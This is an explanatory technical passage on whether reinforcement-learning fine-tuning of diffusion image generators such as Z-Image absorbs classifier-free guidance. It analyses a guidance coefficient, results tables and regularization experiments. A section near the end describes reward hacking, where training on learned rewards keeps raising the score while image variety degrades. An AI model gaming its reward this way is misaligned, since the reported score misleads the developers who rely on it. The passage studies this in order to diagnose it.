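Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models*, measured the part of the drift along the guidance direction. They tuned the image generator Z-Image with the loss from DiffusionNFT, which a different group developed, and a weak penalty for drifting from the base model. To measure $\tau$, they generated images with the base model, added noise, calculated the coefficient at each noise level and averaged the results.

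The final coefficient was negative for all four training rewards. It was about −0.17 for GenEval, PickScore and a combination of three learned rewards, and −0.30 for Human Preference Score v2.1. These values correspond to effective guidance scales between 0.70 and 0.83, slightly below the scale of 1 that corresponds to no guidance.

Yet the model tuned on the combined reward scored like a guided model on most metrics. In the table, DPG-Bench and VQAScore measure agreement with the prompt, and MUSIQ, like DeQA, estimates image quality. Laplacian variance measures fine contrast between neighbouring pixels.

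| Measure | Base, no guidance | Base, guidance set to 5 | Tuned on combined reward, no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPG-Bench | 78.5 | 86.0 | 85.8 |
| VQAScore | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| DeQA | 3.02 | 3.92 | 3.87 |
| MUSIQ | 63.2 | 70.9 | 72.1 |
| Laplacian variance | 1064 | 1279 | 755 |

$\tau$ was −0.17, but it would have been at least 4 if the model had reproduced the base model's guided predictions at that setting. Tuning can evidently match guided scores without copying guidance, so the reward curves from Flow-GRPO are weak evidence for distillation.

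Zheng, Wang and colleagues do not report the size of the remainder, but the angle between the shift and the guidance direction gives a rough estimate. After 360 training steps on GenEval, that angle averaged about 93.5°, so the part of the shift along the guidance direction accounts for only 0.4% of the shift's squared length. In a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are usually close to 90° apart, so most of what the model learned had little to do with guidance.

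For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, by contrast, $\tau$ stayed positive throughout training, although the paper shows it only as a curve. The Flow-GRPO paper made its claim in connection with training this family of models, so the claim may be partly right for them. However, a positive $\tau$ does not show how much of the shift is guidance, and this experiment used DiffusionNFT's loss rather than Flow-GRPO's. No comparable measurement for Flow-GRPO seems to have been published.

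Results from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium also provide indirect evidence against full absorption. When Liu and colleagues sampled DiffusionNFT models at $w = 4$, restoring the base model's unconditional prediction improved the results. If the conditional prediction had fully absorbed a guidance scale of 4.5, this change would have been equivalent to sampling the base model at a scale of $4 \times 4.5 = 18$, which should have made the images much worse.

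### How far to trust the coefficient

The published coefficient is an average of ratios, each with $\lVert G\rVert^2$ in the denominator. Since $G$ shrinks towards the end of sampling, small changes there can produce large ratios. Summing the numerators and denominators separately and dividing once would be safer. The measurement also used noised versions of the base model's images, and the tuned model may behave differently on noised versions of its own images.

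A more basic problem is that a model could reproduce guided images perfectly without having $\tau = w-1$. DiffusionNFT learns something close to an average velocity over finished images, and for guided images this average differs from the guided prediction. In the Gaussian example Liu and colleagues use to explain the midpoint problem, with $w = 2$, a network that learned this average would generate exactly the guided images. But its $\tau$ would be 0.35 at $t = 0.75$, 1 at $t = 0.5$ and 2.8 at $t = 0.25$, while $w-1$ is 1 throughout.

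The coefficient therefore doesn't measure what percentage of the guidance was absorbed. But it is positive at all three noise levels in this example, so the negative averages for Z-Image are still evidence against absorption, though they don't rule it out.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues also changed the angle directly, by keeping the length of the shift in the GenEval-tuned model but rotating it to a fixed angle from the guidance direction at every sampling step. Rotating it towards guidance made images clearer and better matched to the prompt, while rotating it well past 90° quickly ruined them. All the tested angles gave a lower GenEval reward than the original shift.

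This result is not very surprising, because at 0° the rotated shift is a multiple of $G$, so the sampler runs ordinary guidance on the base model with a scale that varies by step. At 180°, it runs guidance in reverse. The experiment is good evidence that guidance helps Z-Image and that most of the reward gain came from something other than guidance, but it does not show that the original shift damaged the images because it lacked guidance.

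### Why absorbed guidance can still be harmful

Tuning can shift the network too far along the guidance direction, just as a user can set the guidance scale too high. The network would then produce oversaturated, less varied images even with guidance turned off. In the one-dimensional example above, a model that perfectly copied the guided sampler would keep one-sixteenth of the conditional distribution's variance.

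Users of the base model can restore that variety by lowering the guidance scale. After distillation at a scale of 4.5, users would have to set the scale to $1/4.5$, or about 0.22, and this would work only if tuning had left the unconditional prediction unchanged.

Absorbing guidance can also be a form of reward hacking. Guidance raises PickScore and other learned rewards, so training on those rewards may push the model further in the same direction after the images have stopped improving. If the reward does not measure the lost variety, the score keeps rising while the model gets worse. Cao and colleagues showed that a guided reference acts as an extra reward for images that guidance makes more common, so using one would not necessarily prevent this.

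Experiments with Conditional Contrast Regularization (CCR) show both the benefit and the risk. Zheng, Wang and colleagues added a loss that pushes the tuned model's estimate of the finished image along the frozen base model's guidance direction. They found this direction by adding fresh noise to the estimate and comparing the base model's predictions with and without the prompt. On GenEval, a moderate push raised $\tau$ from −0.17 to 0.30, DeQA from 3.24 to 4.33 and the reward from 0.938 to 0.960.

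With the combined reward, however, a stronger push did serious damage:

| Weight on the CCR loss | $\tau$ | DPG-Bench | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.17 | 85.8 | 1.456 |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 86.8 | 1.448 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 86.8 | 1.431 |
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 76.2 | 1.385 |

At the highest weight, agreement with the prompt fell below the unguided base's 78.5, even though $\tau$ was at its highest. This does not prove that the extra movement along the guidance direction caused the drop, because such a high weight may have done other damage that $\tau$ does not measure. Zheng, Wang and colleagues sensibly recommend using the coefficient as a diagnostic and not as something to maximise.

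The remainder of the drift includes intended learning as well as any reward hacking. On Z-Image, tuning raised GenEval from 0.258 to 0.938, while the base model reached only 0.667 with guidance set to 5. Because $\tau$ was negative, that improvement must have come mainly from the remainder. Separating the intended learning from any damage requires scores outside the training reward and a measure of how much images from the same prompt vary.
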